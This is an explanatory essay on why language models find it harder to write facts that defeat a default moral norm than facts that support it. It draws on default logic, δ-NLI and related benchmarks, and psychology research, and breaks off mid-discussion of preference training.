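# Why language models struggle to imagine exceptions that defeat a default norm

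## Defaults, exceptions and the abilities at issue

A default norm is a judgment about what is right, wrong or expected that holds unless special facts apply. One example is "You should help your family with funeral expenses." If a relative has no money to spare, that fact is a defeater, meaning that it removes the reason to accept the norm's conclusion. The relative is then an exception, a case that the norm's wording covers but in which its conclusion does not hold. The example comes from *Thinking Like a Skeptic* (Rudinger, Shwartz and colleagues, 2020). The researchers paid crowd workers to complete norms like this one with an "unless" clause and put the results into δ-NLI, a dataset for training and testing language models.

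Experiments since 2020 have found that language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, are better at writing facts that support a default norm than facts that overturn it. This matters to people who use the models to look for gaps in written rules, since a gap is often an exception that the rule's author did not think of. It is less clear exactly what the models find hard, because "handling exceptions" covers several tasks and some of the labels in the research literature refer to opposite things. Logicians and philosophers drew many of the useful distinctions decades earlier, mostly using examples about birds.

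### Tweety and Reiter's rule

Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can reasonably conclude that Tweety flies. On learning that Tweety is a penguin, they withdraw that conclusion, although Tweety is still a bird and the generic "birds fly" (a generalisation without a quantifier, which tolerates exceptions) is still true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines this kind of reasoning as rationally compelling but not deductively valid. Deductive logic is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when any further premises are added. Defeasible reasoning is not monotonic, because new information can defeat a conclusion without casting doubt on any of the premises.

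Writing the exceptions into the rule, so that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches, fledglings and so on, makes the rule harder to apply, as the computer scientist Raymond Reiter pointed out in *On Reasoning by Default* (1978). To conclude that Tweety flies, a reasoner must first prove that she is not a penguin, not an ostrich, and so on down the list. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird can prove none of this, so they cannot conclude that she flies, even if she is the kind of ordinary bird the rule was meant for.

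Reiter's alternative was to let the absence of contrary information do the work. In the notation of his default logic, which Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, set out, the rule about birds looks like this:

bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

The part before the colon is the premise, or prerequisite, which the reasoner must already know or have derived. The part between the colon and the slash is the consistency condition, which needs no proof and is met as long as nothing the reasoner accepts implies its negation. The part after the slash is the conclusion, which the reasoner then believes. "Flies(x)" appears twice because it is both the consistency condition and the conclusion.

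Reiter tested a default's consistency condition against the whole set of beliefs that the reasoner ends up with, which he called an extension. An extension contains the known facts, everything that follows from them deductively, and the conclusion of every default whose premise is in the set and whose consistency condition the set does not contradict. It contains nothing that lacks such support.

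Brewka and colleagues give the example of Professor Jones and the default that professors normally teach. If the only known fact is that Jones is a professor, there is one extension, and in it she teaches. If we also know that she chairs her department and that chairs never teach, it follows deductively that she does not teach. The default's consistency condition then fails, and she does not teach in the only extension, even though the default itself has not been amended. If "chairs do not teach" is itself only a default, there are two extensions, and Jones teaches in just one of them. A cautious reasoner, who believes only what every extension contains, then reaches no conclusion about whether she teaches.

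That last variant is probably the closest to ordinary morality, where the exceptions are mostly defaults too. (The relative with no money for the funeral may be about to inherit the dead man's house.)

Unlike the default about birds, a norm's default case also need not be the statistically typical one, even if the two often coincide. Antoniou, in a tutorial on default logic, gives the presumption of innocence as an example, written accused(x) : innocent(x) / innocent(x). A court's reason for adopting this rule is not that most defendants are innocent. It can be reasonable to draw a conclusion that is not the most probable if the alternative could lead to disaster.

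### Two ways to defeat a conclusion

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock divided defeaters into two kinds, rebutting and undercutting. Suppose that every swan you have seen is white and you conclude that all swans are white. A black swan in Australia is a rebutting defeater, because it is a reason to believe the opposite of your conclusion. Now suppose that Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that not all swans are white, and then Simon, whom you trust, tells you that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, because it is a reason to doubt that Herbert's word is good evidence for the claim. It is not evidence that all swans are white, and Herbert may still be right by accident.

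Both kinds occur in morality. Lying is wrong by default, but if a lie would keep a violent man from finding the person he is hunting, that is a reason to think this lie right, and it rebuts the default. The usual objection to deceiving people still applies, but the reason for lying outweighs it. The philosopher W. D. Ross described duties in this way in 1930. A prima facie duty gives good but defeasible grounds for thinking that one ought to act on it, and another duty may matter more in the circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Ross saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what a person ought to do, all things considered.

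A lie told in a card game that allows bluffing is an undercutting case. The players have all agreed to bluffing, so the fact that a statement is a lie is no longer an objection, and nothing has to outweigh it. Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* uses this example in discussing the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who holds that a fact that counts against an act in one setting may be irrelevant in another, or even count in the act's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects Dancy's idea of a disabled reason with Pollock's undercutting defeaters. Dancy also allows for reversal. The pleasure an act would give normally counts in its favour, but it counts against the act when the people pleased are enjoying someone else's suffering.

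Reiter's notation can express the difference, because the consistency condition does not have to repeat the conclusion. Write the norm about lying as

lie(x) : ¬game(x) / wrong(x)

where ¬ means "not". In words: if x is a lie, and nothing shows that x is a move in a bluffing game, conclude that x is wrong. On learning that x is such a move, the reasoner can no longer apply the rule, and no verdict replaces the old one. The lie about the hunted person, by contrast, brings in a reason for "not wrong". An experimenter who counts an exception only when it makes the opposite verdict true will therefore miss the undercutting ones.

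### Why no list of exceptions is complete

In 1982 Marvin Minsky argued that logic was unsuited to common sense, using flightless birds as his example. McCarthy (1982), in *A Bird Can Fly*, defended logic but conceded the difficulty, which he called the qualification problem. Once somebody writes "birds fly, except ostriches", others will propose further exceptions, including some that no one has heard of before. Those can't be common knowledge, and there is little hope of collecting them all in a database. McCarthy instead proposed a single condition, that a bird can fly if nothing prevents it, and assumed that nothing does beyond what the known facts imply. He also noted that exceptions have their own exceptions, since an ostrich might fly in low enough gravity and dense enough air.

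Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, in *Know your exceptions*, describe the resulting dilemma of turning a default into a strict rule. A rule that lists its exceptions is false if the list misses one. A rule that ends with "unless something interferes" can hardly be false, but it gives almost no information about when it applies. The funeral norm could end with "unless you are poor, estranged from the family or have paid already", but there will be another unusual family that the list doesn't cover. It could instead end with "unless there is a good reason not to", but that wouldn't help anyone decide what to do.

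Millgram (2025), in *Electronic Conformism and Logical Elitism*, offers an explanation of why the list of defeaters has no end. A person with a plane ticket to Zurich will be there next week unless a covid test comes back positive, the alarm clock fails, a strike stops the airport train, or the passport goes missing. Some defeaters are not facts about the journey, such as a funeral at home that matters more than the trip. Millgram argues that treating an inference as defeasible allows for things one has overlooked, and that because people also overlook whole types of things, they cannot set a limit on what needs checking.

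Millgram argues that patching a rule as exceptions come in may not leave few of them, because each new clause brings new cases under the rule, and some of those will be unusual too. An entry form asked travellers whether they had received their vaccinations in the country of arrival or elsewhere, and for one friend the correct answer was both. Adding "both" to the form means deciding which foreign certificates to accept, and some of the travellers it covers will hold unusual certificates. Each kind of exception may also be too rare to justify changing the rule, even if the rare kinds together cause most of the trouble. This second argument is about incentives, and Millgram gives no count to show how much trouble the rare kinds cause. The argument about the form is stronger because it needs only the observation that new clauses bring in new cases.

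A person or a machine can still write a hundred good exceptions to a norm. But nobody can calculate coverage, the share of all relevant exceptions that a search has found, because the total is unknown. An experimenter can only compare a model's output with exceptions that somebody has already collected.

### Four abilities

To write an exception, a model is given a norm and must produce a fact that defeats it. Rudinger and colleagues compare this with the work of a sceptic, who has to "come up with (rather than simply verify)" circumstances that undermine a claim.

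Recognising an exception is a separate task from writing one. The model receives both the norm and the fact, and has to judge how one bears on the other. It assesses a single sentence, whereas writing an exception involves an open-ended set of possibilities. The model must still tell exceptions from counterexamples and errors, a distinction Sacco and colleagues make. If a generalisation says that people can reach a school only by bus or train, and Bob arrives by car, he is a counterexample and the generalisation was false. If every student has a unique card number and Alice's record shows someone else's, the record is an error. But if Eve is a doctoral student with a bursary, she is an exception to "students have no salary", and the generalisation still holds.

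Another ability is revising the conclusion. Pollock distinguishes constructing arguments from deciding which conclusions to accept, and a system could correctly label a fact as a defeater yet still give the default advice. Revision can also involve much more than a single conclusion. Reiter imagined an automated travel consultant that assumes by default that a customer will start from Palo Alto, and plans a whole trip on that basis. If the customer turns out to be starting from Los Angeles, the system has to undo the first leg and possibly the last, and leave the rest alone. It therefore needs some record of which parts of the plan depended on the assumption.

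Choosing tests that could reveal an exception is a different ability again, because the tester does not yet know whether there is one. The traveller who found Pollock's black swan did not have to imagine one beforehand; a reason to look at swans outside the earlier sample would have been enough. Conversely, someone may be able to write "unless it is a black one" and still keep inspecting the same pond. For a written rule, the equivalent choice is whether to test it on another routine case or on an unusual one.

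Success at any of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others. When researchers report that a model is good or bad with exceptions, readers first need to know which task the model performed.

### The problem of direction

Much of the research describes added facts as "strengthening" or "weakening", but the words do not always mean the same thing. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) start from the judgment "It's dangerous to set a fire" and look for contexts that change how acceptable the act is. They call "at a BBQ" a strengthening context because it makes the act more acceptable, and "to get revenge" a weakening one because it makes the act less acceptable. Rudinger and colleagues apply the words to the norm instead. They call a sentence of new information an update. A strengthener is an update that makes the conclusion more likely or better supported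 ("especially if"), and a weakener is one that makes it less so ("unless").

The two conventions agree when a norm expresses approval but are reversed when it expresses disapproval. Comparing the fire example with one of Rudinger and colleagues' norms shows this reversal.

| Default norm | Added fact | Acceptability of the act | Support for the norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| It's dangerous to set a fire | It is at a barbecue | Up | Down |
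| It's dangerous to set a fire | It is to get revenge | Down | Up |
| It is good to respect your parents | They want what is right for you | Up | Up |
| It is good to respect your parents | They are abusive and hurtful | Down | Down |

The barbecue is the exception to the norm about fires, but Rao and colleagues label it "strengthening". Pooling their data with δ-NLI by label alone would mix facts that defeat norms with facts that confirm them. Readers can interpret the labels only if a study states what is being strengthened.

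Revenge makes setting a fire worse but not obviously more dangerous, so it confirms the disapproval in the norm more than the literal claim. Another of Rao and colleagues' contexts, "in a field of dry grass", confirms both. Some acts have no default to defeat. Knowing where someone lives, for example, is morally neutral in itself. Wanting to help the person makes it better and wanting to spy on them makes it worse, but neither motive is an exception to a default norm.

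A weakener may lower the support for a norm without overturning it, so not every weakener is an exception. Having just paid for a new roof is some excuse for giving less towards a funeral, but perhaps not for giving nothing. To capture these differences of degree, Rao and colleagues asked human raters whether a context shifted the morality of the act "significantly" or "slightly", and gave half credit for a slight shift.

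Models can also find a morally relevant fact but get the direction of its effect wrong. Rao and colleagues prompted a model they had trained for the task to give a context that would make "offering people money" less acceptable. It answered with a recipient "in a vulnerable financial situation", which they classed as shifting the judgment the wrong way. This differs from failing to think of a relevant fact, but a simple count of invalid answers would combine the two errors.

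## Writing sentences that support or undermine a default

In 2020, Rudinger and colleagues tested whether language models could write defeaters, not just label them. Their best model, GPT2-XL, wrote a suitable update on 62 to 68% of attempts, compared with 78 to 87% for people. Its success rate was 17 percentage points higher for strengtheners than for weakeners. That gap is the main early evidence that undermining a default is harder for models than supporting one, but it also has causes largely unrelated to models, and possibly others largely unrelated to exceptions.

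### The δ-NLI experiment

Rudinger and colleagues took their starting material from three existing English datasets. SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, supplied about 10,000 pairs of sentences in which the second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. For example, one pair goes from two men and a dog standing among green hills to the conclusion that the men are farmers. Mentioning a sheepdog strengthens that conclusion, and mentioning a tour map weakens it. ATOMIC, a collection of everyday events with their likely causes and consequences, supplied 24,000 more items, for instance that someone who adopts a cat will then buy cat litter. The remaining 10,000 were norms from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of statements about how people ought to behave.

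The norms come without a situation, so whoever writes an exception can choose the circumstances freely. An update to one of the other items has to fit the scene. When raters judged updates from a version of GPT2-XL that had no access to the scenes, they accepted 12.4% of the updates at first but rejected them after seeing the scene. The greater freedom may partly explain why both people and GPT2-XL did best on the norms.

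To collect the updates, Rudinger and colleagues gave crowd workers a paid test on six examples and kept the 230 who did well. For each norm, five workers each wrote one strengthener and one weakener, or reported that no update was possible. The instructions ruled out updates that merely negated the conclusion, so "You need not help with the funeral" would not have counted as an exception to the funeral norm, because it gives no reason.

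Three workers then rated each update on a five-point scale from "weakens a lot" to "strengthens a lot". A weakener counted as correct if the raters judged that it weakened the default even slightly, so a correct weakener need not be an exception.

Labelling these updates was easy. RoBERTa, a small language model that the researchers trained to sort strengtheners from weakeners, labelled 86.2% of the updates to norms correctly, compared with 87.6% for people. It was also within two points of people on the other two sources. But the task was partly a test of wording, because the way people phrase weakeners helps identify them. A version of RoBERTa that was given only the update, without the norm, still scored 71.6%, when always guessing the more common label would have scored 51.6%. Rudinger and colleagues therefore concentrated on the task of writing updates, which they considered less open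 to such shortcuts.

The researchers trained several models to write updates and had people rate the output of two, GPT2-XL and BART-large. GPT2-XL, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, predicts text one word at a time. BART-large first encodes the whole input and then generates its output. The table gives the percentage of updates that raters judged correct.

| Source | People's strengtheners | People's weakeners | People overall | GPT2-XL | BART |
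|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes (SNLI) | 89.7 | 77.2 | 83.5 | 64.4 | 38.2 |
| Events (ATOMIC) | 87.4 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 61.9 | 30.2 |
| Norms (Social Chemistry) | 90.1 | 84.6 | 86.6 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

GPT2-XL and BART got similar automatic scores, which count the words a model's sentence shares with human-written sentences. But the human raters found GPT2-XL about twice as good as BART on two of the three sources.

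Some of GPT2-XL's successes are real exceptions to a norm. When asked to weaken the norm that it is rude to point out someone's weight problem, a model wrote "You are a nutritionist". The gap between requests to support a norm and requests to weaken one was 17 points for GPT2-XL and 34 for BART.

### What produced the gap

Raters also confirmed strengtheners written by people more often than weakeners written by people on all three sources, by 12.5 points for scenes, 18.4 for events and 5.5 for norms. The simple average is about 12 points, so GPT2-XL's gap of about 17 was only about five points wider. This comparison is rough because Rudinger and colleagues give one gap per model across all the sources. If GPT2-XL's gap on norms alone was close to 17 points, most of it was specific to the model, since people's gap on norms was only 5.5.

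It is also unclear whether people wrote worse weakeners or raters had more trouble with good ones. A rater has to work out why a fact undermines a norm, and a fact that seemed decisive to its author may look irrelevant to someone else. Raters failed to agree on 10.2% of the weakeners people wrote for norms and 6.2% of the strengtheners. They rated 3.6% of the weakeners as strengtheners and 1.8% of the strengtheners as weakeners. Rudinger and colleagues used the same rating procedure for the models, so any trouble raters had with good weakeners lowered the models' weakener scores too.

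BART's 34 points probably have another cause. For each item, the researchers checked whether any sentence appeared among both BART's five best strengtheners and its five best weakeners. This happened for 97.5% of the norms, and for 96.5% and 99.5% of the items from the other two sources, compared with 34 to 48% for GPT-2. Since a sentence can't make the same conclusion both more and less likely, BART gave at least one wrong answer on nearly every item. The overlap suggests that the request had little influence on what BART wrote, although its first choices for the two requests may still have differed.

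A model that ignores the request can have a large gap without any special difficulty with exceptions. For example, a model might always write the sentence that most typically goes with a norm, whether the researcher asks for a strengthener or a weakener. For "You should return a book you have borrowed", it would write "Your friend has asked for it back", which raters would mark right as a strengthener and wrong as a weakener. For "You should keep your promises", it would write "Something urgent came up", which is right as a weakener and wrong as a strengthener.

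Suppose that over 100 norms the typical sentence supports the norm 51 times, undermines it 17 times and does neither 32 times. The invented model then scores 51% on strengtheners and 17% on weakeners. The gap between those scores is 34 points and their average is 34%, and both figures were also about 34 for BART. The match doesn't prove that BART worked this way, since many other mixtures of errors would give the same scores. But the invented model can produce BART's scores as long as typical sentences about a norm support it more often than not.

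GPT2-XL can't have ignored the request every time. A model that gives the same answer to both requests is right at most half the time, and GPT2-XL was right more than 60% of the time on every source. But it could have ignored the request on some norms. If it wrote the same sentence for both requests on 34 of every 100 norms, and 24 of those sentences supported the norm while 7 undermined it, those norms alone would create a gap of 17 points, even if it did equally well on both requests for the other 66. GPT-2's two lists overlapped on 34% of the norms, but its first choices must have coincided less often, so this probably explains only part of the gap.

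The errors that Rudinger and colleagues sorted by hand are consistent with this, though the numbers are small. Of 25 BART updates to norms, six were strengtheners when the request was for a weakener, and two were the reverse. GPT2-XL made two errors of each kind. In one of their examples, a model asked to strengthen the norm "It is wrong to kill an animal" instead produced a good exception to it, "You are trying to save the life of a child".

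A stricter score would count only the norms for which both the model's strengthener and its weakener work. The invented model would then score zero, and any gap remaining among the other norms would be better evidence about exceptions in particular.

### GPT-3.5 on causes and effects

*Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning* (Cui, Milikic and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. Its dataset, δ-CAUSAL, covers causes and effects instead of norms. In one example, an earthquake leads to a country's economic decline. A supporter strengthens this link (rebuilding takes a lot of money), and a defeater weakens it (neighbouring countries send enough help months later).

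Three specialists in language processing judged the sentences. They accepted 88.2% of the supporters written by GPT-3.5 and 92.7% of those written by people, a gap of 4.5 points. For defeaters, they accepted 83.8% of GPT-3.5's sentences and 94.5% of people's, a gap of 10.7 points.

Those differences make people look better than they should relative to GPT-3.5, because only the human sentences were filtered. Three other annotators checked each one before the specialists saw it, and Cui and colleagues dropped those that failed a majority vote. If more of the human defeaters were bad, the vote would have removed more of them, which may also explain why people appear to have been slightly better at defeaters than at supporters, the opposite of the result in δ-NLI. The filtering least affects the comparison within GPT-3.5's own output, where defeaters were 4.4 points behind supporters. That gap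 is much smaller than the 17 points for GPT2-XL, although the two studies used different material and judges.

GPT-3.5 also sometimes made the different mistake of simply negating the effect. In the earthquake example, this would be like giving "the economy did not decline" as the defeater. Such a sentence correctly goes against the default, but it doesn't supply a fact that would explain why the effect didn't occur. BART's repeated sentences, by contrast, suggest that it often failed to distinguish supporting a default from undermining it.

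People also seem to have needed help with defeaters. Cui and colleagues had the annotators set each effect months, years, decades or even centuries after its cause, because the annotators often struggled to think of an event that could intervene over a short interval. The annotators also repeated topics when they chose their own. In the health category, for example, they often wrote that exercise leads to weight loss. To add variety, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT suggest 200 keywords for each category, so some of the variety in the human examples comes from language models.

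CEQ and ROCK, two automatic measures of causal strength that Cui and colleagues tested, are examples of direction-blindness, because neither could really tell supporters from defeaters. A good measure should go up when someone adds a supporter and down when someone adds a defeater. CEQ was right on 83.1% of supporters and 17.5% of defeaters, while ROCK was right on 32.5% of supporters and 68.6% of defeaters. Each pair of figures adds up to about 100, as one would expect from a measure that goes up equally often for both kinds of sentence. The low scores therefore don't mean that CEQ has trouble only with defeaters or ROCK only with supporters.

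### When "weakening" contexts do better

δ-Rules-of-Thumb, a dataset Rao and colleagues published in 2023, labels contexts "strengthening" if they make an act more acceptable and "weakening" if they make it less acceptable. When a norm expresses disapproval of an act, the "strengthening" contexts therefore defeat the norm. Human raters accepted 87.6% of the weakening contexts and 84.2% of the strengthening ones, which seems to reverse the pattern, but these rates don't separate contexts that support a norm from those that defeat it.

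A model can therefore score slightly higher on weakening contexts than on strengthening ones and still have real difficulty writing defeaters. Suppose that a model succeeds on 90% of contexts that confirm a norm and 80% of contexts that defeat one, and that 70% of norms express disapproval. Weakening contexts confirm the disapproving norms and defeat the other 30%, so the model's score on them is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 = 87%. Its score on strengthening contexts is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 90 = 83%. The ten-point deficit on defeaters appears as a four-point lead for weakening. If the norms were evenly divided between approval and disapproval, both scores would be 85% and the deficit would not show. These figures are invented, and finding the real ones would require sorting the contexts again by whether each norm approves or disapproves of the act.

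The published percentages also describe what was left after heavy filtering, so they reflect the quality of the finished dataset more than how often a model succeeds on its first try.

The filtering is part of a training loop that aims for varied contexts as well as correct ones. Rao and colleagues first prompted GPT-3 for contexts that would make everyday acts more or less acceptable, but only about half of the results were valid. To filter the results, they trained a critic model on human judgments of which contexts were valid. They then trained a much smaller student model on the 85,000 examples that passed.

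From that point the student generated its own training data. It wrote ten contexts in each direction for a new set of acts, and the critic discarded those it scored as invalid. Another program removed paraphrases by keeping only one of any two contexts that implied each other. "When you're camping in a field of dry grass" implies "when you're camping", but not the other way round, so both would be kept. The researchers trained the student on what remained and then repeated the process, with a much stricter threshold for the critic in the final round.

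Human raters judged 54% of the first student's top answers valid, and 71% of the final student's. The average number of valid, distinct contexts per ten attempts rose modestly, from 4.78 to 5.69.

Rao and colleagues also removed parts of the loop to see what each contributed. When they trained the first-round student on only the single best context for each act and direction, the validity of its top answers hardly changed (59%, compared with 60% for the full version), but the number of distinct valid contexts fell from 5.05 to 2.54. More than half of the valid contexts repeated another. Some of this drop may be due to the smaller training set, which had 53,000 examples instead of 434,000. Removing the paraphrase filter had a weaker effect, lowering the count from 5.05 to 4.97 in the first round and from 5.21 to 4.73 in the second.

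This matters to anyone who uses a model to look for exceptions, because testing only the model's best answer would not have detected the loss. Counting distinct answers does not measure coverage either, since five distinct contexts may all be obvious ones.

The final student also scored higher than GPT-4 when the critic did the marking, with 86% of its top answers judged valid against GPT-4's 77%, but the student had learnt from examples that the critic selected. Human raters gave the same student 71%, 15 points less than the critic did. GPT-3 had no such training, and the critic scored it slightly lower than humans did (53% against 56%). It is quite possible that human raters would have preferred GPT-4 to the student.

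### Models since 2024

All of these models are old (GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and GPT-4 from 2023), so their scores are a poor guide to what the leading models of 2026 can do. No one appears to have published a repeat of the δ-NLI writing test with a model from 2025 or 2026. It is therefore unclear whether the gap between strengtheners and weakeners has closed, at least for everyday norms when people rate the sentences.

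Researchers have continued to use the dataset for labelling. In *NLI under the Microscope*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2025) split its conclusions about scenes into smaller claims and examined how an update affects each one. In one scene, a man with a mallet and chisel is beside his sculpture, and the conclusion is that he is trying to finish it for a church. The update that he has just taken his first strike at the granite weakens the claim that he is finishing, slightly strengthens the claim that the object is a sculpture, and does not affect the claim that it is for a church.

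The workers who wrote the δ-NLI updates had no instructions about which part of a conclusion to attack, so someone writing a weakener could pick the easiest part and leave the rest alone. Two updates with the same label may therefore differ greatly in how much of the conclusion they affect, and a model with a high score might be repeatedly weakening the same sort of claim. Srikanth and Rudinger similarly argue that thousands of examples in a benchmark may test only a few recurring inferences.

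Two newer benchmarks test other things. *DERELAB* (2026) gives the model new evidence and measures whether it withdraws its conclusion, so the model never has to think of a defeater. *ArgGYM* (2026) includes constructive tasks, in which a model has to change the outcome of a dispute between arguments, but the disputes are in ASPIC+, a formal system where arguments built from strict and defeasible rules attack one another. A program checks every answer.

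Models in the *ArgGYM* tests often recovered large parts of an argument's structure without completing the task, and became less reliable as the arguments interacted more. They also varied in how well they used the available ways of changing the result. Training a small, four-billion-parameter model with rewards from the checking program more than doubled the number of tasks it completed, with most of the improvement in the constructive ones. So models can learn to build defeats when the material is explicit and a program can verify the result. For a norm about funerals, the model has to supply the defeating facts about families and money itself, and only a person can judge whether they count.

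### How exceptions occur to people

People wrote the reference updates in δ-NLI and δ-CAUSAL, so these include only what came to the writers' minds. Rudinger and colleagues warn that workers who write examples on request tend to give the same salient answers, which are a small part of the valid ones. Psychologists have studied how people bring such examples to mind, mostly for causes rather than norms.

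In *Conditional reasoning and causation*, the psychologist Denise Cummins and her colleagues called exceptions to causal claims "disabling conditions", meaning events that prevent an effect even though a relevant cause is present. The researchers gave people short arguments built on causal statements and varied how many disabling conditions each statement had. In a later experiment, reported in *Naive theories and causal deduction* (1995), Cummins found that disabling conditions and alternative causes affected people's judgments more strongly than the logical form of the argument did.

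*Neural correlates of causal power judgments*, a later study that reviews this work, gives an argument about a woman called Marilyn: if she takes an antidepressant, her depression will lift; she is taking one; so it will lift. The argument is logically valid, but people accept it less readily the more disabling conditions they think of, such as a missed dose. According to the review, people spontaneously think of these conditions when they reason from cause to effect, but they think of alternative causes when they reason from effect to cause. Children show the same pattern.

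Cummins later put the relationship into a formula:

W = B × α / (α + disablers)

W is a person's estimate of the probability that the cause will bring about the effect, and B is how believable they find the mechanism. The constant α determines how quickly the estimate falls as they think of more disabling conditions. With B = 0.9 and α = 2, someone who thinks of no disabling conditions puts the probability at 0.9. One condition lowers it to 0.6, two to 0.45 and three to 0.36. On this model, the first exception lowers the estimate the most, and someone who fails to think of any will be far too confident in the rule.

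When people think quickly about moral matters, they seem to leave out some possibilities altogether. Phillips (2017) describes experiments, conducted with Fiery Cushman, that used short stories. In one, Josh is driving to the airport when his car breaks down near a busy junction. Participants judged whether he could hail a taxi, mend the car by banging on it, teleport, sneak onto public transport without paying, or sell the car in exchange for a lift. Half the participants had a second and a half to answer and the rest had as long as they liked, but both groups judged the same 144 events.

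In *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, an article for TheScienceBreaker, Phillips reports that people in a hurry said the immoral or irrational options were impossible almost 40% of the time, while people with time to reflect rarely did. The effect was stronger for immoral acts than for irrational ones. Time made no real difference for ordinary options such as the taxi. Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the result for immoral acts in a registered report, a study whose methods are reviewed before the data are collected.

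These participants were judging options that someone else had listed, so the experiments do not directly measure what people think of unprompted. *How we know what not to think* (Phillips, Morris and Cushman, 2019) reviews a wider range of research and concludes that people by default consider actions that are both likely and generally valuable. That is a sensible way to choose what to do at the roadside, but it is less suitable for finding exceptions, which are often unlikely and sometimes involve somebody behaving badly. For example, a person who considers only likely and respectable behaviour will not think of Plato's exception to the rule that one should return what one has borrowed, in which a friend lends you a weapon while sane and asks for it back when mad.

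However, people can find exceptions quickly when told to look for them. In *Cognitive processes in imaginative moral shifts*, Tepe and Byrne (2022) described immoral acts to participants, such as an airline passenger having a Muslim passenger moved because he does not want to sit next to him. Participants rated how acceptable each act was and then completed the sentence "it would have been morally acceptable if…". Some had only 20 seconds to read the instructions and complete the sentence.

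Both groups then rated the acts as more acceptable than before, and the 20-second group changed its ratings as much as the group without a time limit. A third group, which wrote a title for each act instead, hardly changed its ratings. People could therefore write something that changed their own judgment, which is an easier standard to meet than the one raters applied in δ-NLI.

The participants' answers resemble the two ways of defeating a conclusion. Some participants gave a fact that removed the objection, such as that the other passenger had been rude, so religion was not the reason for moving him. Others gave a competing duty, such as protecting people from a passenger who was behaving threateningly. For immoral acts in the first experiment, answers that removed the objection were more common. A few participants wrote that the act would have been acceptable if the man had not done it,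 the same mistake GPT-3.5 made when it denied the effect.

In two further experiments, Tepe and Byrne gave participants 20 seconds for a first attempt and no time limit for a second. Participants' ratings mostly shifted further on the second attempt, but they tended to develop the circumstance they had already thought of rather than switch to another. Asking another person may therefore be a better way to get a second exception than giving the first person more time.

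## How training favours the typical case

Developers first train language models to predict text that people have written, then train them on example answers, and later on judgments about which of two answers is better. Each stage can make a model more likely to produce the stock exceptions to a norm and less likely to produce unusual ones, although researchers have measured this effect mostly on poems, stories and survey answers rather than on norms.

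### What writers leave unsaid

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, questioned the assumption that how often people write about something matches how often it happens. A mismatch between the two is called reporting bias. For example, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, note that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe", because breathing is too obvious to mention.

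*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) describes likely events as under-represented in text and unlikely ones as over-represented. An exception is usually the less likely event, so this bias might help models with exceptions, but writers are also selective about which exceptions they record. A killing in self-defence gets into newspapers, court reports and novels, whereas someone who keeps a borrowed umbrella because its owner has moved abroad seldom writes about it. The exceptions a model has read about most are therefore probably the dramatic ones, which may not be the most common in life.

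Writers also tend not to mention what is absent. Someone captioning a picture of a dog and a cat, for example, is unlikely to add that there are no parrots. Kamath and colleagues searched collections of image captions for negations and checked samples by hand. They estimated that real negations occur in 0.1% of the captions in LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, and in 3.2% of the training data for a newer model, Molmo. Many exceptions to norms are absences, such as a relative's lack of money for the funeral, so writers may leave these out too. This is a guess, because captions are an unusual kind of writing and people arguing about right and wrong often say "unless".

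More text doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it comes from writers with the same habits. Kamath and colleagues tested models that handle both images and text, and found that larger models and more data did not by themselves produce the missing skills. Asking caption writers to include what they would normally leave out did help. However, in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) asked language models for the typical colours of objects, and their results suggest that very large models can overcome some reporting bias. A model can pick up a banana's colour from many indirect clues, but there may be fewer clues to an exception that nobody has written down.

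### Predicting the next word

In the first stage of training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Its penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 90 of every 100 passages that begin a certain way go on to mention an emergency, the model predicts best by giving that continuation a probability of 90%.

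A model that has learnt this perfectly can still write unusual exceptions, but will do so rarely. An exception with a probability of 1% has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in ten independent attempts, and a 63% chance in a hundred. A program that always picks the most likely continuation will never produce it.

The probability a model gives a sentence is also a poor guide to whether the event it describes is possible. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that models give to pairs of sentences differing in one word. In one pair, the first sentence has an explorer giving a car a parking ticket, which is odd but possible, and the second has a brake doing so, which is impossible. "Brake" is more closely related to cars than "explorer" is, and models often gave the impossible sentence the higher probability.

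The researchers tested 35 base models, which have only been through the first stage of training, on 154 English pairs, and a subset of them on 57 Mandarin pairs. Every model scored at or below chance when the impossible word fitted the topic and the possible word did not. Models did better when the possible word was typical or when the impossible word was off topic. Size did not help with the hardest pairs. In Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance during training, even as it improved on the others.

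All of the impossible sentences gave an action to something that isn't alive, and Michaelov and colleagues measured sentence probabilities without asking the models what is possible. If asked, a chatbot might correctly answer that brakes don't issue parking tickets. But the result matters for writing exceptions, because a good exception often involves something unrelated to the norm's usual subject. A model that relies on related words may be more likely to write a familiar sentence about borrowing books than one about the lender's madness, even if only the second gives a reason to keep the book.

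### How a preference for familiar text sharpens probabilities

In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and the developers train the language model to produce the kind that they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters have a typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text. They write the reward that the model learns from as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

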